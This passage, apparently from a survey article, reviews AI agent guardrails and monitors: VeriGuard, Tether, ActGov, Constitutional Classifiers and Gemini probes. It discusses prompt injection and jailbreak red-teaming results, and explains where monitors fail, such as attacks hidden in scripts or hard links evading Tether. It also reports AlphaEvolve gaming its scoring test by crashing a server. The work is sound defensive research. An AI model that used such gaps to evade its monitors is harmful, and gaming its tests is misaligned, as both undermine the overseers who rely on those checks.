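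In the paper's examples, some of o1's rules were too broad and others too narrow. One banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Another did not flag heating a kettle filled with wine as unsafe. o1's rules also caught 87% of risky program code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. One driving rule made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five meters, while the hand-written version adjusted the following distance. *AIR* (2026) later tested GPT-5 and found the same two problems. Some rules were too specific, such as one about metal forks in microwaves that missed other dangerous objects, and others were so general that they caused false alarms.

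*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that writes new code for every check. A language model reads the safety rules and a record of what the agent did, makes a plan, and writes a short program that produces the verdict. The program can call functions that people have written in advance. One test used 316 questions about hospital data from physicians, nurses and administrators, who may each see only certain databases. With GPT-4, GuardAgent's verdict was right in 98.7% of cases. A language model that judged the same cases without writing code was right in 97.5%, but it identified exactly which data were off limits in only 68% of the forbidden cases, compared with 97.5% for GuardAgent.

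Xiang and colleagues also report that GuardAgent beat "hardcoded safety rules", but these were instructions added to the agent's prompt, not program code. The paper doesn't test GuardAgent against an ordinary table of roles and permissions, which would be the natural comparison. GuardAgent's main advantage is that it can handle a new agent or rule without a programmer. Its disadvantage is that the model can make a new mistake at every check, while a mistake in a Cedar rule stays in one place, where someone can find it.

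ShieldAgent (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) is designed on the assumption that some translated rules will be wrong. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents, turns them into temporal logic, splits vague ones and merges duplicates. The system then learns a weight for each rule from examples of safe and unsafe behavior, because treating every rule as absolute could cause many false alarms. It blocks an action if taking it would lower the probability of a safe outcome by more than a set tolerance. Suppose that taking an action breaks one rule and not taking it breaks none. Under the paper's formula, the action lowers the probability by about 0.24 if the rule's weight is 0.5, and by about 0.91 if the weight is 3. With a tolerance of 0.3, the system allows the action in the first case and blocks it in the second.

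This makes bad rules less harmful, but it also lets an agent break a correct rule if its weight is low. On a benchmark with 1,080 rules for web agents, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the broken rules and raised false alarms in 4.8% of harmless cases. Every monitor in this comparison received the same policy, so the 90.1% measures how well ShieldAgent applies rules, not how faithfully GPT-4o translated them. When ShieldAgent supervised a live agent on the software platform GitLab, the share of successful tasks that also complied with the policy rose from 23% to 51%.

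### Finding translation errors

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) concludes that the main difficulty is interpreting the English, not writing the code. The hospital rules fit this, as do the circuit specifications that Gemini often mistranslated. Checking the formal rules more thoroughly wouldn't help much on its own, and even a proof about guardrail code wouldn't show that the rule was translated correctly.

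One remedy is to translate each rule back into English. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model only fills in a fixed form for each sentence, and ordinary code turns the forms into rules. A model then describes each rule in English and compares it with the original sentence, and a person reviews the rules that look wrong. This would probably catch the Cedar rule that forbids all repeated entries. It might not catch the problem with rule 5.1, because "no writing without confirmation" sounds right and the problem is visible only in the program that sets the flag.

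Over-blocking needs a different test. *AutoCedar* (2026) first has a model write small policies called floors and ceilings. A floor describes requests that the final policy must allow, and a ceiling limits what it may allow. A verifier then checks the final policy against all of them. For the hospital, a floor could require the policy to let a doctor place a routine order marked as routine. With that floor, the verifier would have rejected the policy that accepts only "stat". Someone still has to think of the right floors. In AutoCedar, a language model can also replace the human reviewer, so a misunderstanding could affect both the policy and its test.

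*NOMOS* (2026), which also turns written policies into checks on tool calls, measures violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for an airline agent and 11 for a retail agent, so it never grades a version of the system by the rules that version enforces. A similar set of rules for the medical records could show how many of the 167 original-task runs that Cedar blocked in the set-up with hand-written checks contained a real violation.

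## Guardrail code with machine-checked proofs

The generated hospital policy passed every automatic check for well-formed rules, but it would have blocked nearly every attempt to write to a record. A machine-checked proof can go further by showing that a monitor has a stated property for all possible inputs. The proof's value depends on who states the property and how the monitor gets its inputs.

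### How VeriGuard refines a policy

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts with a description of the agent and a request in English, such as "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses" (an example from the paper's prompts). A language model turns the request into a Python function that takes certain arguments, here the list of recipients, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The model also writes preconditions, which must hold before the function runs, and postconditions, which must hold afterwards. A postcondition for the email rule could be "if the answer is 'allow', every recipient has a company address".

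The function and its constraints then go through three stages:

1. **Validation.** A model lists ambiguities, such as whether a subsidiary counts as part of the company, and the user resolves them. If no user is available, the model picks the most plausible reading.
2. **Testing.** A model writes unit tests and repairs the function until it passes them all or reaches a maximum number of attempts.
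3. **Verification.** Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that if the preconditions hold, the function finishes and the postconditions then hold. Logicians write this as {pre} code {post} and call it a Hoare triple. If the proof fails, the error or counterexample goes back to the model for another attempt, again up to a maximum.

A function that checks only the first recipient would pass any single-recipient test but fail verification. One counterexample is a list with a colleague's address followed by an outsider's. A successful proof covers lists of every length, including those that no test contains.

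### When code and constraints share a mistake

If the function checks whether each address ends in "company.com", and the postcondition defines a company address the same way, the proof succeeds even though the code lets the agent email mallory@notcompany.com. Nagini misses the error because it only checks the code against the constraints, and both contain the same mistake.

VeriGuard's design makes such shared mistakes fairly likely. The model writes both the code and the constraints from the same request, and in later rounds it sees the previous code when it rewrites the constraints. After a failed proof it may change either one, so it could remove a real conflict by weakening a correct constraint. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only as reliable as the user's check of the constraints. That check may still be easier than reviewing the code, since a postcondition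 can be one line long even when the function is longer.

The proof also assumes that the arguments passed to the guardrail code are correct. At run time, a language model reads the agent's inputs and outputs and fills in the list of recipients. That text can contain an attacker's instructions, and the model can also make mistakes without any attacker. The worked example in VeriGuard's extraction prompt gives a recipient's address as dng@example.com in the reasoning but dona@example.com in the result.

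### VeriGuard's benchmarks

The main test was Agent Security Bench, whose attacks include instructions hidden in tool outputs and false entries planted in an agent's memory. Miculicich and colleagues compared VeriGuard with a language-model judge that received the same information and simply decided whether the policy allowed the action. These are averages over four kinds of attack:

| Agent's model | Successful attacks, no defense | Successful attacks, judge or VeriGuard | Tasks completed, judge | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
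|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 0% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 0% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 0% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

The judge stopped every attack without any code or proof, so VeriGuard's advantage is that the agent completes more tasks. Much of that advantage probably comes from how VeriGuard responds to a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 38.1% of its tasks when VeriGuard blocked the whole action. When VeriGuard instead explained the violation and asked for a new plan, the agent completed 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. The version in the table combines the explanation with a block on the offending tool call.

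The results are similar when the stages are added one at a time. The first draft of the function cut the average rate of successful attacks from 53.5% to about 10%, and the rate had reached 0% before formal verification began. Verification therefore couldn't lower the measured rate any further, though it may have removed errors that the benchmark doesn't trigger.

VeriGuard's verdict was right in 100% of cases on the questions about access to hospital data, compared with 98.7% for GuardAgent. On a test of rules for web agents, it was right in 95% to 97% of cases, slightly below the 98.4% of AGrail, which relies on a language model for its checks. With GPT-4.1, VeriGuard caught every violation in that test, but about 9% of the actions it blocked were allowed by the rules. Proving that the code meets the model's own constraints doesn't rule out such errors.

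### One upload command with two verdicts

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind and Google, check the shell commands of coding agents. These are harder to check because a command that runs a script can read files and contact servers that its text doesn't name. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system first. It records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and holds its network traffic at a proxy. It then translates this record into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

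The policy relies on information-flow labels, which record how sensitive and how trustworthy a piece of data is. Tether's levels of confidentiality are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, in rising order, and data is also either Trusted or Untrusted. When data from several sources comes together, the result gets the stricter value of each part:

(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted).

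*Agenra*, a paper on a related policy language (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), explains the reason with an example: adding public text to a private report doesn't make the report public.

In Sistla and colleagues' example, a company's server inventory is Sensitive and a status report is Public. The agent may read the inventory, but only Public files may go to an outside website. It then runs three commands:

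| Command | Label of the report afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allowed |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Sensitive | Allowed |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Denied |

The two upload commands are identical. Copying is harmless in itself because the data stays on the machine, but every copy carries the label, so the agent can't avoid the label by going through a temporary file. If the agent later copies a public template over the report, the report becomes Public again because the old content is gone. Appending the template would leave it Sensitive.

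Cedar, the language of the generated hospital rules, evaluates each request separately, so it has to allow both uploads or deny both. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can refer to past events, can distinguish them, but it keeps no labels and needs a separate pattern for each chain of copies. With three copy-like actions, covering chains of up to four copies takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and a chain of five would still go undetected.

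The agent's working memory has a label too. If the agent displays a Sensitive file, that memory becomes Sensitive, and so does nearly everything the agent writes from then on. System calls don't show which bytes a program used, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first.

### A proof about runs of any length

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The monitor runs the same definitions that the theorems are about, so there is no separate formal model of the policy that could differ from the code.

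Their benchmark policy has 24 rules with many exceptions, and they proved seven properties of it. One is that if the agent's memory starts at Sensitive or below, it never becomes Secret. The proof is by induction over the agent's actions. The property holds at the start. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise the memory's label, and the policy denies both if the source is Secret. After an allowed read or receive, the memory's new label combines labels that are at most Sensitive, so it is also at most Sensitive. All other actions leave the label unchanged.

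A language model writes these proofs or looks for a run that breaks the property. The model can fail to find a proof, but the kernel would reject a wrong one. People still have to judge whether the seven properties are the right ones. This is easier than judging how 24 rules interact over a long run, and the properties can stay the same when the rules change. The properties also cover much more of what an agent can do than VeriGuard's constraints, which describe a single function call.

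### Every in-scope attack blocked

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. A run was in scope if every action ran in the foreground and Tether could trace and interpret it.

| Benchmark | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

A monitor that misses 1% of attacks would still have about a 3% chance of catching all 344. The researchers also refined the policy on benchmark runs, so it may do worse on new tasks. Of the 74 false positives, 50 were unrequested edits to protected files, which a cautious owner might want to stop anyway. Another 17 came from commands such as whole-disk searches, which open secret files whether or not the agent needs them. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for each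 attack.

An open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. With Tether's policy in its instructions, it caught 89.2% and blocked 3.5%, fewer than Tether. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts, which it could not recognize from the command line. But the selection of runs favors Tether because it leaves out attacks that Tether can't interpret.

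Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena require an understanding of content. For example, an agent may put malicious code into a file it is supposed to edit, without changing any label. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases, which Tether doesn't follow in detail. It is unclear from the wording whether these are shares of all the runs that could be replayed. If they are, 64.5% of runs in the first benchmark and 93.6% in the second were outside Tether's scope. Tether can still refuse every background process and database connection, but that would probably stop a lot of ordinary work.

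### Parts that have to be trusted

The theorems are about sequences of abstract actions. For them to protect a real computer, several things outside the proofs have to work:

- the operating system, the tracing tool, the disposable file system and the network proxy
- the translation of system calls into abstract actions
- Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime
- the labels that people assign to files and websites, and the choice of properties to prove

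The translation is probably the weakest of these. To test it, the researchers generated chains of file operations, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared the resulting labels with the correct ones. They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to steal secret files or change protected ones. Against an early version of Tether, 40% of these attacks succeeded. One gap was that Tether missed hard links, which give a file a second name. Two rounds of fixes brought the rate to 0%. A valid proof about the policy could not have prevented the early attacks, because the monitor never received the actions it would have denied.

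Lean has had bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text function whose compiled code gave a different result from its logical definition. Together, the two results produced a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes a more serious bug, in the kernel, that let a malicious program make Lean accept any theorem. According to a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture exposed this bug. The developers fixed both bugs within days, and a proof written in good faith is unlikely to depend on one like them. But a language model writes Tether's proofs, and the Lean Language Reference's *Gold Standard* recommends additional, independent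 checkers when a proof may come from an "unaligned AI".

One experiment suggests how errors divide between the proved and unproved parts. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes 105 million automated tests of a file-compression program written and proved in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found one in Lean's runtime and a way to crash an unproved part of the program.

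The rules can be wrong as well. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a monitor in Lean for customer-service agents. A language model drafted its 45 rules from the benchmark's English policies, and people corrected them. The researchers proved that the monitor's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules. No call that the rules forbid ran with the monitor in place, compared with at least 33 without it. But a language-model judge that compared the agents' behavior with the English policies found violations in 6.5% of conversations, down from 9.7% without the monitor. Some of these were the judge's mistakes. Others involved requirements that nobody had formalized, or happened because a model had wrongly recorded that the customer agreed.

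Proofs can also help when someone changes the rules. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that should delete file A once and file B once. The monitor has a list of permissions, with one deletion of B followed by one deletion of A, and each call uses up the first permission that matches it. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, an agent that deletes A first can no longer delete B, although it can now delete A twice. Their method can prove that a change still allows every sequence of calls that was allowed before. Of 51 revisions, it approved all 21 that met this condition and none of the 30 that didn't. Approval doesn't show that a change is safe, since raising a limit from one email to two would also pass.

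### A solver that searches for gaps between rules

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof tool to check rules against each other. A language model proposes the rules from descriptions of the agent's tools, examples of normal tasks and records of attacks. The rules refer to a fixed set of records, each with a few possible values, rather than to raw text. These records cover, for example, whether an action sends data out, whether the task calls for that, and where the recipient's address came from.

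Before deployment, the solver Z3 looks for a combination of record values r and a verdict v such that

Domain(r, v) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Assertion(r, v).

In words, the values are possible, but the policy's verdict on them breaks a safety assertion that someone has stated in advance. Suppose the only rule is "deny sending data if the task doesn't call for it", and the assertion is "never send data to an address from injected text". Z3 would find the case in which the task calls for sending data but the address comes from injected text. The model then proposes another rule. Two yes-or-no records and six possible origins for the address give only 24 combinations, and the solver covers them all. Once the solver finds no more violations, an administrator reviews and approves the rules.

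Zhang and colleagues tested the result against instructions hidden in tool outputs. On the AgentDyn benchmark, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent, they found:

| Source of the policy | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn examples, with human review | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Half of those examples, no human review | 28.3% to 53.3% | 0.4% to 0.7% |
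| Examples from another benchmark | 10.0% | 0% |

The policies without human review also came from other models and went through fewer rounds of refinement, so the missing review may not explain the whole drop. The range depends on which model proposed the rules. In the last row, the policy blocked so much that the agent was nearly useless. Some of the 19 published rules are very specific, such as one about checking a bank balance after a payment, which may partly explain why they transfer badly.

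The solver can't detect such over-blocking without assertions about what the policy must allow, like AutoCedar's floors.

The solver also doesn't check whether the records are true. A language model records, for example, whether an address came from the user or from injected text, and if the record is wrong, the rules apply to the wrong case. Since the policy had passed the solver, the 2 of 280 attacks that succeeded (0.7%) must have got through because a record was wrong or no assertion covered them. For ActGov, the proof therefore replaces tests of how the rules combine, which become harder to do by hand as rules are added. Only tests on real tasks can show whether the records are accurate and whether the agent can still do its work.

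## Classifiers trained on examples generated from written rules

ActGov's solver can check its rules because each rule refers to a few records with a few possible values. A rule like "don't help people make chemical weapons" seems very hard to write in that form, because a question can be worded in endless ways and much of the relevant chemistry is also in textbooks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) keeps such rules in English. A language model generates many examples from the rules, and another model learns from these to separate permitted from forbidden content.

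Anthropic built these classifiers to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. The main concern is universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Someone without expertise would need many correct answers to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less useful.

### From a constitution to training examples

The constitution is a list of content categories, some harmful and some harmless. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful categories include obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals. The harmless ones include school chemistry and gardening advice. They also include other crimes, such as phishing, so that the classifier learns to flag only chemical weapons.

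Sharma and colleagues build the training set in four steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic hasn't trained to refuse, writes questions for the categories and then harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
2. Models and programs vary these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. The meaning, and so the label, stays the same.
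3. In automated red-teaming, a model receives descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks.
4. The researchers add harmless conversations from contractors and fine-tune language models on the result, which means that they train existing models further.

Training on more data and more kinds of variation generally made the classifiers harder to get past. Adding automated attacks helped less reliably. The researchers left them out of the chemical-weapons version because the supposedly harmless examples from that step were too close to the harmful categories.

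Other groups also put a lot of work into the harmless side. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a freely downloadable classifier from the company Astroware AI, with a constitution of 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, a model also writes harmless prompts on the same topic, with much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose. A classifier that merely reacts to alarming words would get these wrong. On seven public benchmarks, the smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. (The developers attribute most of the misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks.)

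Generated examples also tend to resemble each other more than real prompts do. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) counters this by using 74 models to write pairs of risky and harmless examples. The generation prompt in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) lists 25 openings from earlier examples for the model to avoid.

### Scoring an answer while it appears

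Anthropic's first system has two classifiers. The input classifier classifies the whole prompt once. Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier estimates after every token (a word or part of a word) the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

For an answer of T tokens, let y be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let p(t) be the estimate after t tokens. Training minimizes the loss

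λ × L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p(t)),

where the sum runs over all t from 1 to T. BCE, short for binary cross-entropy, is −ln p(t) for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p(t)) for a harmless one. If the answer is harmful, an estimate of 0.1 costs 2.30, an estimate of 0.5 costs 0.69 and an estimate of 0.9 costs only 0.11. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. It helps to prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

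In use, a single high estimate stops the answer, even if later estimates would have been low. During training, the researchers therefore gradually replace p(t) with the highest estimate so far. They make the change gradually because using the highest estimate from the start would let only the highest-scoring token contribute to learning, which can make training unstable.

A lower threshold catches more harmful answers and blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points in false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

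This procedure probably explains why the harmless categories in the constitution improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. If a classifier reliably gives harmless questions low scores, developers can lower the threshold without breaking the limits, and the lower threshold catches more attacks.

### The red-teamed system and the affordable one

In the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get detailed answers to ten dangerous questions and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 of them actively participated. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they report the figure as "over 3,000" hours. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary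 safety training, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

A deployment fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answers, so one report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. A better classifier wouldn't have helped, because the fault was in the connection between the monitor and the guarded system.

The prototype in this test refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so it wasn't usable as a product. A later system had better results, but it covered only chemical weapons and used smaller models. It refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000, and increased computation by 23.7%.

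The 95% is more convincing because the held-out attempts used techniques that were absent from the training variations. But programs and models composed those attempts, for only ten target questions, and no people were trying to beat this particular system. Sharma and colleagues also built an improved version for the prototype's broader rules. It refused about 1.74% of traffic and did better than the prototype on the recorded attacks, but the red-teamers never had a chance to adapt to it. The paper therefore doesn't show that any single system withstood thousands of hours of attack at an acceptable refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty for the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

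When an output classifier stops an answer partway through, the user can still see the text already shown. In a test of 10,000 attempts, 1.17% produced harmful information before the classifier stopped the answer.

The increase in refusals was small on average but larger for chemists. The chemical-weapons system blocked another 3.4% of ordinary chemistry questions from WildChat, on top of the 3.6% that the guarded model refused by itself. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so some of the problem may disappear as models improve.

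### Reading the answer together with the question

An output classifier that reads only the answer can miss harm when the answer's meaning depends on the question. Ferrando's theorem describes this situation, in which a monitor can't distinguish two histories that require different verdicts. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer in light of the prompt. They then developed two systems that need less compute and had red-teamers attack all of them. A serious failure here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

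| System | Serious failures | Attack queries | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Per query, the exchange classifier had less than half as many serious failures as the older design, and Anthropic's summary says that it cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. But these are small numbers. Suppose that the two systems were equally robust. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 failures would have had a 24.5% chance of falling on it. We would expect 3.7 failures, and the probability of two or fewer is

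0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25.

Chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable about one time in four. The same test gives a probability of about 0.15 for the final system against the older design, and about 0.045 if we pool the three newer systems, which had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. This is weak evidence that judging answers in context helps, though there is also a good reason to expect it to. We chose to pool the systems after seeing the data, and the bounty rules and some of the questions changed between tests. The systems also guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much. And queries aren't independent trials, since one skilled person may send thousands of them.

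Outside experts later found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version with substantial effort. Red-teamers found none for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

### A cascade and a probe

The exchange classifier uses 50% more compute than the older design, so Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that uses less in front of it, an arrangement called a cascade. Only the exchange classifier can cause a refusal, so the first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

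The cascade reduced compute by a factor of only about 1.8. The rest of the overall 5.4-fold reduction, a factor of 3, came from a newer and better optimized second-stage classifier. The first stage accounted for 77% of the remaining compute because it ran on everything.

The final system replaces that first stage with a linear probe. When a language model processes a token, it produces internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability. The guarded model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In one example by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

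A probe this simple needs careful training. The researchers average its raw scores over 16 neighboring tokens, because one stray high score could otherwise block a harmless answer. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is −1.4, which corresponds to about a 20% probability of harm. The score of 8 alone would correspond to more than 99.9%.

They also changed the loss. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless passage, and only one later becomes harmful. The ordinary loss pushes the estimate for the shared passage toward 50%, because the passage belongs to a harmful answer half the time. The new loss gives each position a weight proportional to e^z, where z is its averaged score, so a position with a score of −4 gets about 1/3,000 the weight of one with a score of 4. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless while adding almost nothing to the loss, but a confident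 false alarm in a harmless answer still adds a lot.

The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate exchange classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). Combining them works well because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. The probe might still share blind spots with the guarded model, whose activations it reads. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

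Anthropic ran the final system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, and its flag rate was 0.05%. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but the 0.38% was measured on different traffic and with a constitution limited to chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073%, so the final system's rate is about a third lower. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

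The 40-fold cut in cost also depends on comparing the final system with the exchange classifier, which was more expensive than the design it replaced. Against that older design, the cut is about 29-fold. In either comparison, the cost falls from an amount a company would notice to one it can mostly ignore.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. This is a difficult field for a classifier because requests from attackers and defenders look very similar. Their data came from security experts, ordinary traffic and language models, and they trained most of the probes only on short prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, though, and many of the probes failed on long ones:

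| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Newly generated jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe, learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Probe, highest average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

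Averaging scores over a whole text can hide a few high ones. If 100 tokens score 10 and the other 900,000 score −1, the average is still about −1. Taking the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but a stray high score is more likely among a million tokens. The best compromise is to average over short stretches and take the highest average. Anthropic's probe works similarly, averaging scores over neighboring tokens and escalating if any one average is high.

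Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. At least in this case, choosing the right way to combine the scores was therefore worth more than adding data.

In Google's cascade, unlike Anthropic's, the probe flags or passes the clear cases itself and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash classifying 8% of the prompts, the error was lower than with the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars are wide. Results like this have informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini.

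The results for newly generated jailbreaks, in the last column of the table, are much less encouraging. Even the best of these detectors missed a fifth of them, and the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed more than two fifths. Their overall error measure gives these misses little weight because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting is reasonable when attacks are rare, but it means a detector can score well while a determined attacker gets through. Kramár and colleagues write that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

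They also automated the design of the probe. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far, tried about 2,500 designs. It independently came up with taking the highest-scoring tokens, and it produced a probe about as good as the best human designs. But people had to build the test used to score the designs, and AlphaEvolve exploited mistakes in such tests. When the researchers used it to improve their jailbreaks, for example, it learned to crash the server, because the test counted a missing response as a success.

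### Synthetic runs of software agents

For software agents, the shortage of examples is worse. Harmful runs are rare and seldom public, and labelling a long run takes an expert. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, generate the runs instead. Their system, AuraGen, works in three stages:

1. A language model receives a description of an environment and its tools, and writes a user request with a harmless plan for fulfilling it.
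2. A model inserts a chosen type of risk. It can change one step, replace several steps, abandon the task for a harmful one, or take a harmful detour and still finish with the original last step.
3. A reward model, a network trained to score outputs, rates each risky plan from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as whether the later steps still make sense after the change. A filter uses the scores to keep or discard the plan.

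*AgentDoG* (2026) describes a similar approach that starts from the risk. For each run, the method picks a source of risk, a way of failing and a consequence, and a group of models builds a task around them. Both methods can produce examples of rare failures on demand.

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 plans and used them to train Safiron, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. They estimate that each plan costs less than two cents to generate even with GPT-5, so the whole set would cost under $400. The mix of examples mattered more than their number. Changing the mix from three harmless plans per harmful one to four harmful plans per harmless one raised the share of risky plans caught by 15 to 20 percentage points, while increasing the number of examples from 2,000 to 10,000 often added only 2 to 5 points.

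On the researchers' own benchmark of 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans, Safiron classified 94.9% correctly and caught 97.3% of the risky ones. The paper calls the second figure precision, but by its own definition it is recall. These figures imply Safiron flagged about 7% of the harmless plans. GPT-5, working only from instructions, caught 99.0% of the risky plans but must have flagged about 95% of the harmless ones. Training on synthetic examples clearly reduced over-blocking. Still, if one plan in 1,000 were risky, Safiron would raise about 69 false alarms for each risky plan it caught.

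The benchmark probably overstates Safiron's accuracy. Huang and colleagues describe it as strictly held out from training, but they trained AuraGen's filter on reviewers' decisions about which benchmark plans to keep. This likely had little effect on detection, since accuracy in a smaller experiment was 93.9% without any filter and 95.1% with it. The larger problem is that the benchmark resembles the training data. Models made the risky plans in both sets by inserting risks in the same four ways, and one of the eight models used to create the benchmark had also written the training plans. Human reviewers removed bad and repetitive examples, but a classifier could still do well by recognizing signs that a step had been inserted.

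A better test used plans that two people had edited by hand to make them harmful. It covered two multi-agent systems, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless plans for each. With a second model converting the plans into a standard format, Safiron's accuracy was somewhat lower than on the benchmark but still above 90%. That is a good result for a small sample, though AuraGen had generated both the harmless plans and the plans that the two people edited.

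Safiron also checks only the plan. If an agent later follows instructions planted in a web page, the harmful step will not have been in the plan that Safiron approved. *StepGuard* (2026) criticizes AuraGen's data on this point and instead labels every step in its generated examples, so that a monitor can learn to check each action against what the agent has seen so far.

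## The biology classifier on Claude Fable 5

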